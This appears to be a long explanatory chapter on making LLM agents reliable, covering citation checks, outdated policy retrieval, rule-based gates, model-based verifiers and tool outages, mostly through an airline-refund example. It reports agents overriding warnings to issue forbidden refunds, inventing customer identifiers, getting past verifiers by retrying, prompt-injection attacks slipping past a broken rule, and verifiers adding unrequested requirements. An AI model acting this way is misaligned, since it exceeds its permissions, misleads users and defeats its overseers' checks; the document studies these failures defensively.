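To check whether an answer's citations support it, a reviewer or a second model splits the answer into single claims and compares each one with the passage it cites. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, is six out of eight, or 75%. Citation recall, the share of claims supported by a citation, is six out of ten, or 60%. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains medical search agents, would count the other four claims as fabricated because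 they either have no citation or don't follow from the passage they cite. Small specialised models match large ones at this checking, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), so it can take little compute.

However, the comparison shows only that the passage supports the claim. A claim supported by an overruled judgment can pass this check and still be wrong. Magesh and colleagues therefore also required the source to be legally applicable, which human experts had to assess.

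*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It lists 27 errors that legal agents make, and separates invented sources from real ones wrongly applied. It also counts errors in the process, such as misreading a tool's output, so an agent can give a correct answer and still fail. Across 18 systems, between 89 and 99% of runs contained at least one error. These aren't normal error rates, because of the closed-ended questions, the researchers kept only those that six other models got wrong on every attempt.

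### A refund under the old policy

The airline customer in the earlier example booked an uninsured economy ticket five days ago and has changed plans. The current policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. In this version of the example, last year's policy allowed seven days, and both policies are still in the search index.

The agent looks up the reservation and correctly reads the fare class, the booking date and the lack of insurance. It searches for the rule on cancelling economy tickets. The two versions are worded almost identically, so their scores are close, say 0.83 for the old one and 0.81 for the new one. The harness inserts only the top passage, which is the old version. Five days is within that version's seven-day limit, so the agent cancels the ticket, refunds $300 and quotes the policy to the customer.

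The cancellation tool is permissive and reports success. The old policy counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which allows sufficient text to contain a false answer. A citation check would also pass, because the passage does say seven days. The money is lost without any warning from the tools or these checks.

### Possible remedies

The simplest approach is to give the agent more text. If the harness had included both versions of the policy, the agent could at least have noticed the conflict. But longer inputs also contain more material that doesn't apply, and findings get lost as a context fills up. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that every model did better with short excerpts than with full guidelines, whether the researchers supplied the right guideline or the model had to find it. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2% with the right excerpt. The comparison somewhat favours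 the excerpts, because the researchers wrote the test cases from them. Letting the model retrieve more than three guidelines also helped little, since the extra ones competed with the right one.

Abstention would help if the agent saw both versions without dates, because the text would then be insufficient. It wouldn't help in the refund example, where the agent saw only one version and had no reason to doubt it. Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would also lose some correct answers, since the models tested by Joren and colleagues still answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly. Combining a sufficiency check with the model's own confidence worked better, raising the share of correct answers among those the model gave by 2 to 10%. But after the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples that included "I don't know", it abstained less than before and gave more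 wrong answers.

Dates address the refund error more directly, if the harness shows them to the model. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prefer the revised evidence, the share of its answers containing outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but it was no better at including the whole revision. The newest version isn't always the right one, since a ticket may keep the terms under which the airline sold it. A policy document therefore needs to include both the date it was written and the bookings it covers.

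Removing old versions from the index is safer than relying on the model to choose the current one. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that searches only published documents and keeps the version history separate. But copies can exist elsewhere. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), the system kept giving outdated answers after it began fetching the records that marked older content as superseded, because an unmarked duplicate remained active. At the airline, the seven-day rule might still be in a staff training guide or in the agent's own notes from last year.

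A live lookup is the strongest of these options for a rule that decides whether a payment is made. The airline could provide a tool that takes a reservation number and returns whether the ticket is refundable today. The agent would no longer have to find the policy, choose a version or compare dates. Someone has to build the tool, keep its rule current and make sure it is available when the agent needs it. The agent could also skip the lookup or misread the result, and a cancellation tool that doesn't check eligibility itself would still issue the refund.

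## Rules that reject forbidden actions

In the refund example, the airline lost money because its cancellation tool never checked whether the policy allowed a refund. A rule-based gate adds this check as a fixed test that the harness applies to a proposed tool call, using the call's arguments and the current database records. The harness runs the tool only if the call passes. Otherwise, it leaves the database unchanged and sends the agent a message giving the reason, so the error no longer goes unnoticed.

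Developers also use language models to catch an agent's mistakes. A model that reviews its own work has little evidence of an error once a permissive tool has reported success. A filter on the agent's final text checks the reply to the customer only after the ticket is gone. A second model can review the call before it runs, as a gate does, but its verdict can vary from run to run, and it may misread the policy in the same way as the agent.

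*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older test in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 plans that broke the rules of the task. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to today's models. But a rule-based validator would reject every plan that broke the rules, provided it encoded them correctly.

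### A cancellation rule as code

Here is the airline's cancellation rule as a gate might apply it:

```
before cancel_reservation(id) runs:
    r = the reservation with this id
    if the customer has flown any part of r:   reject "trip already started"
    if hours since booking <= 24:              allow
    if the airline cancelled a flight in r:    allow
    if r is business class:                    allow
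    if r has travel insurance:                 allow
    reject "no ground for cancellation applies"
```

None of the "allow" lines applies to the uninsured economy ticket booked five days ago, so the last line rejects the call, whether the agent overlooked the policy or found last year's version.

False claims by the customer also don't affect the gate, because it reads the booking time from the database. In one task in the tests by Reddy and colleagues, the customer lies about when they booked. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16.

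The insurance line is looser than the real policy. The customer gives the reason for cancelling in conversation, so this gate can't check whether the insurance covers it.

### Four gates at the simulated airline

Reddy and colleagues tested four gates in the airline domain of *τ²-Bench*, where 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures had been silent. One gate applied a cancellation rule like the one above. Another checked baggage changes against the customer's free allowance. A third blocked any change to the number of passengers, and a fourth blocked writes to a record that the agent had not yet read. The researchers ran all 50 tasks with and without the gates:

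| Agent | Runs per version | Without gates | With gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The second row makes it unlikely that the first result was luck. Both rows cover the same 50 tasks, though, so they don't show that the gates would help as much on new ones. The GPT-5.2 result has no replication, and its interval nearly reaches zero.

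The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent. Without them it solved 8% of the tasks on all five attempts, and with them 26%.

A gate that never rejects anything leaves a run unchanged, so a real effect should appear on the tasks where gates fire. For gpt-4o-mini, at least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Weighting the two changes by their share of tasks gives back the overall gain:

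0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 12.4 points

With GPT-5.2, the gates fired on 18 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. On the other tasks, it fell from 76.9% to 74.4%. The gain therefore depends on how often an agent attempts forbidden actions. On eight tasks chosen because they provoke such attempts, the gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success by 30 points.

### Refusing compared with warning

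A rejection also tells the agent which rule it broke, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from this message instead of the block. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, separated the two. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same airline rules in different forms, with 100 runs of each:

| How the rules reached the agent | Tasks solved | Forbidden writes carried out |
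|---|---|---|
| Policy document only | 39% | 26 |
| Each record also listed the actions the rules forbid | 52% | 4 |
| First attempt returned a warning, an identical second attempt went through | 49% | 8 |
| Gate refused the call every time | 54% | 0 |

The success rates in the last three rows are too close to tell apart, so most of the gain in completed tasks seems to come from the information. Only the refusal stopped every forbidden write. When the agent could override a warning, it typically did so under pressure from the simulated customer. In one run it cancelled an ineligible ticket "as a goodwill gesture".

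### Which blocks were right

Reddy and colleagues checked every rejection against the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as justified if the reference solution also avoids that write. The table includes a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they tried but left out of the main experiment. The last column gives the change in success when they removed one gate from the set of five:

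| Gate | Blocks | Justified | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered success. Differences of a few points could be noise, but there is no sign that the other gates helped agents finish more tasks. Even when a gate correctly blocks an action, the agent may then stall and leave the task unfinished.

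The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. It has to combine the customer's cabin class and membership level to judge a baggage change, which leaves more room for error than checking whether the number of passengers has changed. Because a gate is deterministic, an error in it blocks everyone who makes the same legitimate request, whereas a model that sometimes misreads the baggage rule inconveniences only some customers.

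A second case shows how such an error can escape review. The airline doesn't let customers change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it does let them upgrade the cabin, and one tool handles both changes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the policy into rules, and the resulting rule blocked the tool for all basic economy tickets, including for upgrades. Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the false blocks when it reviewed the refusals against the full policy.

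### Rules that nobody wrote

Missing rules are harder to notice than bad ones, because they never produce a rejection to investigate. Yu and colleagues tested their gate with gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model. The share of executed writes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail shop. Of the 40 violations left in retail, 21 broke two clauses that the gate had no rule for. One restricts where a refund can go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.

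The program that counted the violations had also mishandled both clauses at first. Before the researchers corrected it, it reported a retail violation rate of 3.3% with the gate, less than half the later figure. A low violation rate is therefore reliable only if the rules used to count violations are correct.

In the airline tasks, the gate refused 226 attempts, and the agent carried out only 116 writes, compared with 353 without the gate. The agent still solved more tasks with the gate (47.6%) than without it (39.2%), although the gain on single attempts is within the margin of error.

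### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash or encounter an incomplete record. The developer has to decide in advance whether the tool call then goes ahead (failing open) or stops (failing closed). Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open. If a gate crashed, the harness logged the error and ran the call, so bugs in the gates could not add false blocks.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error. The gate treats missing data as an error.

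Missing data can make a rule allow a forbidden action even when nothing crashes. In the cancellation rule above, a missing booking time is fairly safe, because the 24-hour line doesn't apply and the call still needs some other ground. A missing flight status is riskier, because the first line blocks the call only if the record shows that the customer has flown. A business-class passenger who has already landed could therefore get a refund. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues prefer rules that state what must be true, such as "allow only if the record shows that no flight has departed".

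They also measured how rules can fail, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in text the agent reads. One rule for a workplace chat application was supposed to block messages to unknown recipients. It checked an argument called "recipient", which the tools it guarded did not have, so it never blocked anything. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials. Replacing the rule with a broader one stopped every attack but reduced success on legitimate tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

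Failing closed is usually better for consequential writes, since the airline can process a cancellation late but may be unable to restore a wrongly cancelled seat. However, one bug can then stop all cancellations, so someone has to receive an alert and be able to handle requests by hand. For a simple lookup, failing open does little harm unless the data is private.

### Turning a written policy into rules

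Somebody has to translate the policy document into tests that a program can run. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) tried four ways of translating the airline's 1,242-word policy into logical constraints for Z3, the solver also used in the contract tests.

When a model wrote the constraints directly, the code was full of syntax errors. Sending the errors back for repair produced valid code of 50 to 60 lines, but it left out many essential rules. A commercial tool from Amazon then produced about 600 lines, which a model judged to cover around 95% of the policy. Even so, the result allowed forbidden cancellations, because it contained a rule like this:

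booked within 24 hours → may cancel

For a ticket booked five days ago, the left side is false, and in logic an implication with a false left side is true whatever is on the right. The solver asks only whether "may cancel" contradicts any constraint. Nothing does, so the gate lets the call through. People who read "you may cancel within 24 hours" understand that they can't cancel later, but the constraint has to include that explicitly:

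may cancel ↔ (booked within 24 hours, or airline cancelled, or business class, or insured)

In the fourth attempt, Winston and colleagues reviewed the constraints by hand and repaired rules that failed when they ran the benchmark. The final results come from the same benchmark, so they probably overstate how well the method works. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the share of writes that were wrong fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct writes, and overall success rose only slightly. GPT-4o extracted the facts for each check from the conversation, so an error such as a wrong booking date could lead the solver to a wrong decision even when its logic was correct.

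A rule can also be too broad or too narrow. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, a rule can require the user's confirmation before a bank transfer to anyone outside the family. The researchers had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules for a simulated household robot. Given a vague guideline about not pouring liquids unsafely, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. For a coding agent, its rules protected the configuration files named in its examples but not similar ones.

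Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for the household rules. By the usual definitions, nearly all the blocks were justified, but the rules missed more than a quarter of the dangerous actions. However, the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, so it is uncertain exactly how often the rules missed dangerous actions or blocked safe ones.

Some machine-written rules are unusable. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the retail policy said to authenticate the customer first, but the initial rule written from it blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login. No conversation could have moved past that step. When the researchers switched off their automatic checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules were unusable. A frontier model similarly wrote a login rule for the airline,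 which has no login tool, so the rule would have refused every call.

These defects are easy to detect by comparing each rule with the list of tools. A rule with the wrong meaning is harder to find. A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rules to recordings of the agent working without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Any company that keeps logs can easily run this test, although it can't detect a missing rule.

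In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts the rules, then a person goes through the policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable restriction on writes has at least one rule. Sankar and colleagues prove mathematically that their gate applies its rules exactly as written. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the airline's document, just as a solver's guarantee doesn't cover a wrong formulation.

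Drafting the rules may now be easier than interpreting the policy behind them. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a model wrote 16 airline rules in one call, and they gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. Interpreting the policy is still hard. For example, Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate takes account of flights already flown, but Zhang and colleagues removed that restriction because the benchmark's own reference solutions contradict it.

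The policy also requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but doesn't make clear whether one "yes" can cover several changes. Of the writes by Yu and colleagues' unguarded airline agent, 66.3% were violations if each change needs its own confirmation, and 36.8% were if one confirmation can cover a batch. The airline has to decide which rule it wants, because even better translation software couldn't determine that from the policy's wording.

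### What a rule cannot decide

A gate can enforce a rule only if recorded data shows whether an action is allowed. Zhang and colleagues found that their airline gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which solved 73.0% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. The model rarely attempted forbidden actions. In 38 of its 57 runs with a wrong write, the only errors were in the details of an otherwise suitable call, such as the flight, payment method or passenger data. The database shows whether a ticket can be changed, but not which flight the customer asked for.

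Replaying the rules over the runs without a gate would have predicted this. The rules fired in 24 of 100 runs by Qwen3-235B but in only 7 of 200 by Qwen3.6-35B. Newer models may commit fewer violations of this kind, but the researchers caution that their small sample can't separate the effect of a model's generation from that of its size or training.

Gates can be worth having even when they don't raise the success rate. Across five Qwen models from 2026, Sankar and colleagues found that at least 33 forbidden calls changed the database without their gate, and none did with it. Average success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the gate explained its refusals, but the change was not significant.

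Rules are harder to apply to tools that accept arbitrary commands. A gate can read the reservation number in a cancellation request, but it can't reliably predict what a long command-line script will do. Sankar and colleagues' gate refuses calls whose effects it can't model, which is safe but blocks much of the work that coding agents do.

### Putting the rule inside the tool

If a tool already enforces a rule, a gate for the same rule adds nothing. The retail tools in *τ²-Bench* already reject requests to cancel an order that is no longer pending. With Reddy and colleagues' gates, the success rate on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted. The researchers recommend leaving out such gates or building the policy into the tool.

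However, the retail tools enforce only part of the policy. Yu and colleagues' retail gate blocked 208 calls, 84% of them for missing confirmation, which the tools don't check. The success rate was about the same with the gate (50.2%) as without it (52.4%). But if each change needs its own confirmation, 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with it. So the similar success rates don't mean that the retail tools already prevent every violation.

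When a company controls the tool, the tool is usually the best place for the rule, because the check then applies to every agent, employee and script that uses the tool. The tool can also check and update a record in a single database transaction, so nothing else can change the record between the check and the update. A separate gate protects the database only if every consequential call passes through it and the data it reads is current. If the airline's agent can also run scripts against the reservation database, a gate on the cancellation tool won't stop it from cancelling a ticket with a script.

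A separate gate still makes sense when another company owns the tool, or when agents need tighter limits than staff. An airline might let a supervisor cancel an ineligible ticket for a grieving customer but not want an LLM agent to do so. A rule inside the shared tool would have to depend on who is calling, while a gate that handles only the agent's calls can reject all such cancellations.

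## Model-based verifiers and recovery after a rejection

A model-based verifier is a separate call to a language model that checks a proposed action or answer against the request and the evidence, then accepts or rejects it. It is used for judgments that depend on what a text means, such as which flight a customer asked for or whether a passage supports an answer, because a fixed rule can't make them.

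After a rejection, the agent has to revise its action, explain to the user why it can't help, or bring in a person. Small models often do this badly. There is less evidence on stronger models, but it is more encouraging.

### What fixed checks cannot judge

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) built a question-answering agent with fixed checks and a model-based verifier, and counted what each caught. One question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who sailed for England and explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then picked the wrong navigator, moved on to James Cook, and never finished.

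Every completed step passed the fixed checks, because each result had the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. Another rule, checking the type of each step's input, could have stopped this chain, since the third step needed a region and received a person. But if the second step had returned the wrong region, the types would have matched, and only a check on meaning could have found the mistake.

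The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model. Without checks, every run hit a step or token limit before the agent answered. With fixed checks and no separate planning stage, the agent answered four of the five questions correctly. Some of that improvement may come from a simple guard against repeated tool calls, which the unchecked versions also lacked.

The model-based verifier contributed little. It rejected three answers, compared with 24 for the fixed checks, and only one of those rejections led to a new answer that passed. That rejected answer contained a placeholder instead of an answer, which three lines of code could also catch. The verifier also rejected all five plans it reviewed because none could guarantee what a search would return, a requirement that no revision could meet.

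Afoud and Wu also tried two larger models informally. These models finished their runs but sometimes gave fluent answers about the wrong person. The model-based verifier, which is meant to catch this kind of error, rejected some answers that had passed every fixed check, but the paper gives no counts.

### A verifier at the airline and the shop

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran a much larger test on *τ-bench*, with 2,970 runs across the airline and retail tasks. They compared three designs. In the first, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. The second added a planner and a verifier that checked each action for general correctness. The third also gave the verifier explicit policy rules. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and used the same model for every role within each design.

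An audit program then looked for violations, such as skipping an identity check or inventing a customer number. A "safe success" is a run that reached the correct final state without any. The table compares the first and third designs:

| Model and domain | Solved, no verifier | Solved safely, no verifier | Solved, with verifier | Solved safely, with verifier | Tokens used with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
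| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Safe success exceeded 5% in only one setting, at 5.3% for GLM-4-9B with the second design. The verifier accounts for only some of the extra tokens, because the planner also adds calls and lengthens later inputs.

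The paper's headline figure is that verifiers stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions. The figure comes from retail, where the verifier stopped 94.1% of the forbidden tool calls that GPT-OSS-20B proposed. The paper sometimes calls this a share of episodes, but defines it in the results as a share of proposals. If the verifier rejects an action three times and the action then runs anyway, that counts as three interceptions and one miss.

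The violations help explain how that figure is compatible with almost no safe successes. The audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool returned an account. The verifier would probably have allowed this, because its instructions were to approve any search for a customer's identity. The 94.1% can hardly include most of these violations, because all the verifiers together made only about 2,500 rejections in 1,980 runs.

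A fixed rule suits this problem better. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The rule would also have to accept identifiers that the customer supplies.

### How often the agents recovered

The abstract gives recovery rates from 21% down to nearly zero, but the two figures come from different measures. The 21% is GPT-OSS-20B's success rate after policy rejections in the airline runs. By the same measure, it recovered in 17% of retail runs and GLM-4-9B in 6%. The near-zero figure covers a narrower group of safety rejections, of which GPT-OSS-20B had only three in retail.

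These agents also failed most tasks when there was no rejection or tool error. Those runs succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with only rejections. The low recovery rates therefore reflect the agents' weakness more than the harm done by a rejection. Only 7.7% of runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded, though harder tasks may produce more of both.

### A rejected refund, step by step

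In one recorded airline run, a customer asked GPT-OSS-20B to cancel a booking and refund it in full, saying they had made it ten hours earlier. The agent looked up the reservation, which showed an earlier booking date than the customer had claimed, a basic economy fare and no insurance. The agent still planned the refund. The verifier rejected this, listed those facts and suggested a transfer to a human colleague. The harness then told the agent that it had blocked the action and asked it to try again.

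The agent's revision was a message explaining why it couldn't give a refund. The customer insisted twice that the booking was only ten hours old. The agent relied on the database record both times and then transferred the customer to a person, which the benchmark scored as a success.

If the agent had instead sent the same refund request again, the verifier would probably have refused it for the same reason, and the agent would have learned nothing new. In this system such retries happen within a single conversation turn, so they use tokens but not turns. An agent does use turns if it goes back to the customer between attempts, for example to apologise and ask for the booking number again before proposing the same refund. GPT-OSS-20B had 15 turns, and once they ran out the customer would have had neither a refund nor a transfer.

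The verifier rarely rejected several proposals in a row. Over 95% of the time, it rejected one and accepted the next. Sah and colleagues report that nearly 85% of interventions ended with the agent looping or stalling, so most of these failures must have come after the verifier had accepted another proposal.

### Letting the last proposal through

After three rejections in one turn, the harness in this experiment ran the last proposal anyway, so that the run could continue instead of looping endlessly. The audit still counted any violation that followed. This rule is reasonable for an experiment but dangerous for a real airline, because an agent could get a forbidden refund by proposing it three times.

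The researchers also rescored the recorded runs as if the third rejection had ended them. Only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached that point, and only one of those went on to succeed, so a hard stop would have lost one successful run. In all 28, the verifier gave the same reason for each rejection, so more retries would probably not have helped. Rescoring can't show whether the agents would have done better if the harness had prompted them to hand over to a person.

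Stopping at the first rejection can do much more harm. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a coding agent that had one attempt at each software problem. Discarding the patches that a model-based verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct.

### Giving reasons and asking for help

An agent that receives only "not executed" has to guess what was wrong. Sankar and colleagues compared this bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Their gate was rule-based, but the agent faces the same problem after a model-based rejection. Across five Qwen models, the results were:

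| | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks solved | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Giving reasons for refusals clearly reduced pointless repetition, but the gain in solved tasks could be due to chance. The recovery rates look worse than they are because policy forbids some of the refused actions, so the agent should never carry them out. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, recovered more often with reasons but solved fewer tasks. In most of the tasks it solved only with bare refusals, it received no refusals when reasons were available, so the reasons can't explain the difference.

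The gate could also suggest a correction. In a later test on recorded refusals, a program searched for a permitted version of each call refused because of its details. It found one for 88 of 252 calls, typically one that sent the refund to the original payment method. The agents never saw these suggestions, so their effect on recovery is unknown.

Results from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are much better. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 that checks actions outside the agent's restricted workspace. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checked 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half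 of refusals.

The agent receives a reason for each refusal and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Repeated refusals halt the agent. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) gives the threshold as three refusals in a row within a turn, or ten within 50 recent reviews.

Stronger models don't explain the whole difference, because the tasks and measures also vary. A programmer can often reach the same goal by a safer route, but a cancellation that policy forbids has no permitted version. Finding an acceptable solution after one refusal is also easier than completing a whole task. But the OpenAI figures show that low recovery isn't inevitable. They are weaker evidence of whether the refusals were right, and the reviewer still missed about 10% of the invented test cases in which an agent overstepped its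 task.

### When the verifier makes the same mistake

An agent and its verifier can share blind spots, particularly when both are the same model. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites 2025 work by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when these came from an outside source.

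Adding more checks doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time, and its verifier accepts every right output and one in six wrong ones. After one check, 88% of the accepted outputs are right. In simulations with a verifier of this strength, Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, found that a second check raised the figure to about 98%. But the simulation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the same sixth of the wrong outputs gets through every time, the figure stays at 88% however many checks there are. In general, if the agent is right with probability p and a share b of its errors always gets through, the limit is:

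p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

Iyengar found such errors among 11,015 wrong answers that a 2024 model gave to competition maths problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call. On a set of difficult science questions, though, nine calls cut wrong acceptances by about a quarter, so whether voting helps depends on the task.

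Newer models seem to have more varied weaknesses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as verifiers. On average, their sets of mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The verifiers missed some errors because they treated partial evidence as complete, and falsely blocked some work because they added requirements that nobody had set.

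A different model can therefore be a useful second reviewer if it is good enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

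### Retrying until something passes

Repeated attempts also make an acceptance less informative. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. If half of the agent's proposals are good, about 90% of those accepted are good. With the same verifier, the figure falls to 33% if only one in twenty proposals is good.

The uninsured economy ticket is the extreme case because no cancellation is permitted, so any acceptance is a miss. If the verifier's mistakes are independent between attempts, the agent has a 10% chance of getting a cancellation accepted on the first attempt, 27% within three attempts and 65% within ten. A rule-based gate would reject the call on every attempt.

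*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with maths solutions from Qwen3-8B. The verifier compared only the final answers with a key, so a solution could pass with faulty reasoning. Mathematicians checked 300 accepted solutions and judged 28% wrong when at least one of the first two attempts had passed, but 49% wrong when the first four had all failed. Two model judges badly underestimated the second figure, putting it at 24% and 13%.

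A verifier can also become less reliable when the agent improves. In Iyengar's data, a standard set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right. Verifiers that give scores showed a similar gap between a weaker and a stronger model, but it disappeared when each model had its own pass mark. A developer who upgrades an agent therefore has to measure again how often the verifier misses errors, using the new agent's mistakes.

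## Tool outages and workflows that stop halfway

Most safeguards add another service that has to respond before an agent can finish. A solver may run on its own server, retrieval needs a search index, and a model-based verifier needs a connection to a model provider. An approval gate needs a queue and a person to review the requests in it. Splitting a task adds no new service, but it adds model calls, any of which can time out.

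### How availability multiplies

Availability is the share of time that a service works. For services that fail independently, availabilities multiply just as the success rates of an agent's steps do. Suppose a flight change needs a booking database, a policy search, a fare solver, a verifier and an approval service, and each is available 99.5% of the time:

0.995⁵ ≈ 0.975, or 97.5%

Each service is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, but the airline can't complete flight changes for almost 18 hours. Some customers can wait, so their changes are delayed rather than lost.

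Services often fail together because they share a cloud provider or a database. This reduces a chain's total downtime, since the airline would lose only 3.6 hours a month if its five services always went down at the same moment. But it also makes backups less effective. Two search services that are each up 99.5% of the time would both be down for about a minute a month if they failed independently, but for the full 3.6 hours if every outage came from a database they share.

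AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a large failure of this type that occurred in October 2025 and involved ordinary automation, not an LLM agent. A software fault deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in one region. For almost three hours, new connections to DynamoDB failed, as did parts of AWS's sign-in, computing and call-centre services.

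AWS's customer support site switched to another region, as planned. It could also bypass a service that supplies account data if that service failed to respond. But the service responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. A backup that starts only after an error does not protect against a service that returns wrong data without reporting an error.

Problems continued after the database came back. The system that manages servers had so many connections to renew that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, until engineers limited new work and restarted machines. Thousands of agents retrying at once could overload a booking system in the same way, so a harness should space out retries and cap their number. Some data-warehouse clusters were also stuck halfway through replacing their servers, and operators finished restoring them more than a day after the database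 recovered.

### What an error message leaves open

After a failed tool call, the agent has to work out how much of the action happened, which it can't tell from a timeout alone. If nothing happened, as when a bank declines a card, the agent should retry. If the action succeeded but the tool returned an error because the reply was lost, the agent should carry on. If only part of the action happened, for example if the airline charged the card but issued no ticket, the agent should complete the missing part.

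*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested whether checking the state of the world before retrying makes agents more reliable. The tests ran Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, in a simulator. One task was to create and activate a customer record and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice.

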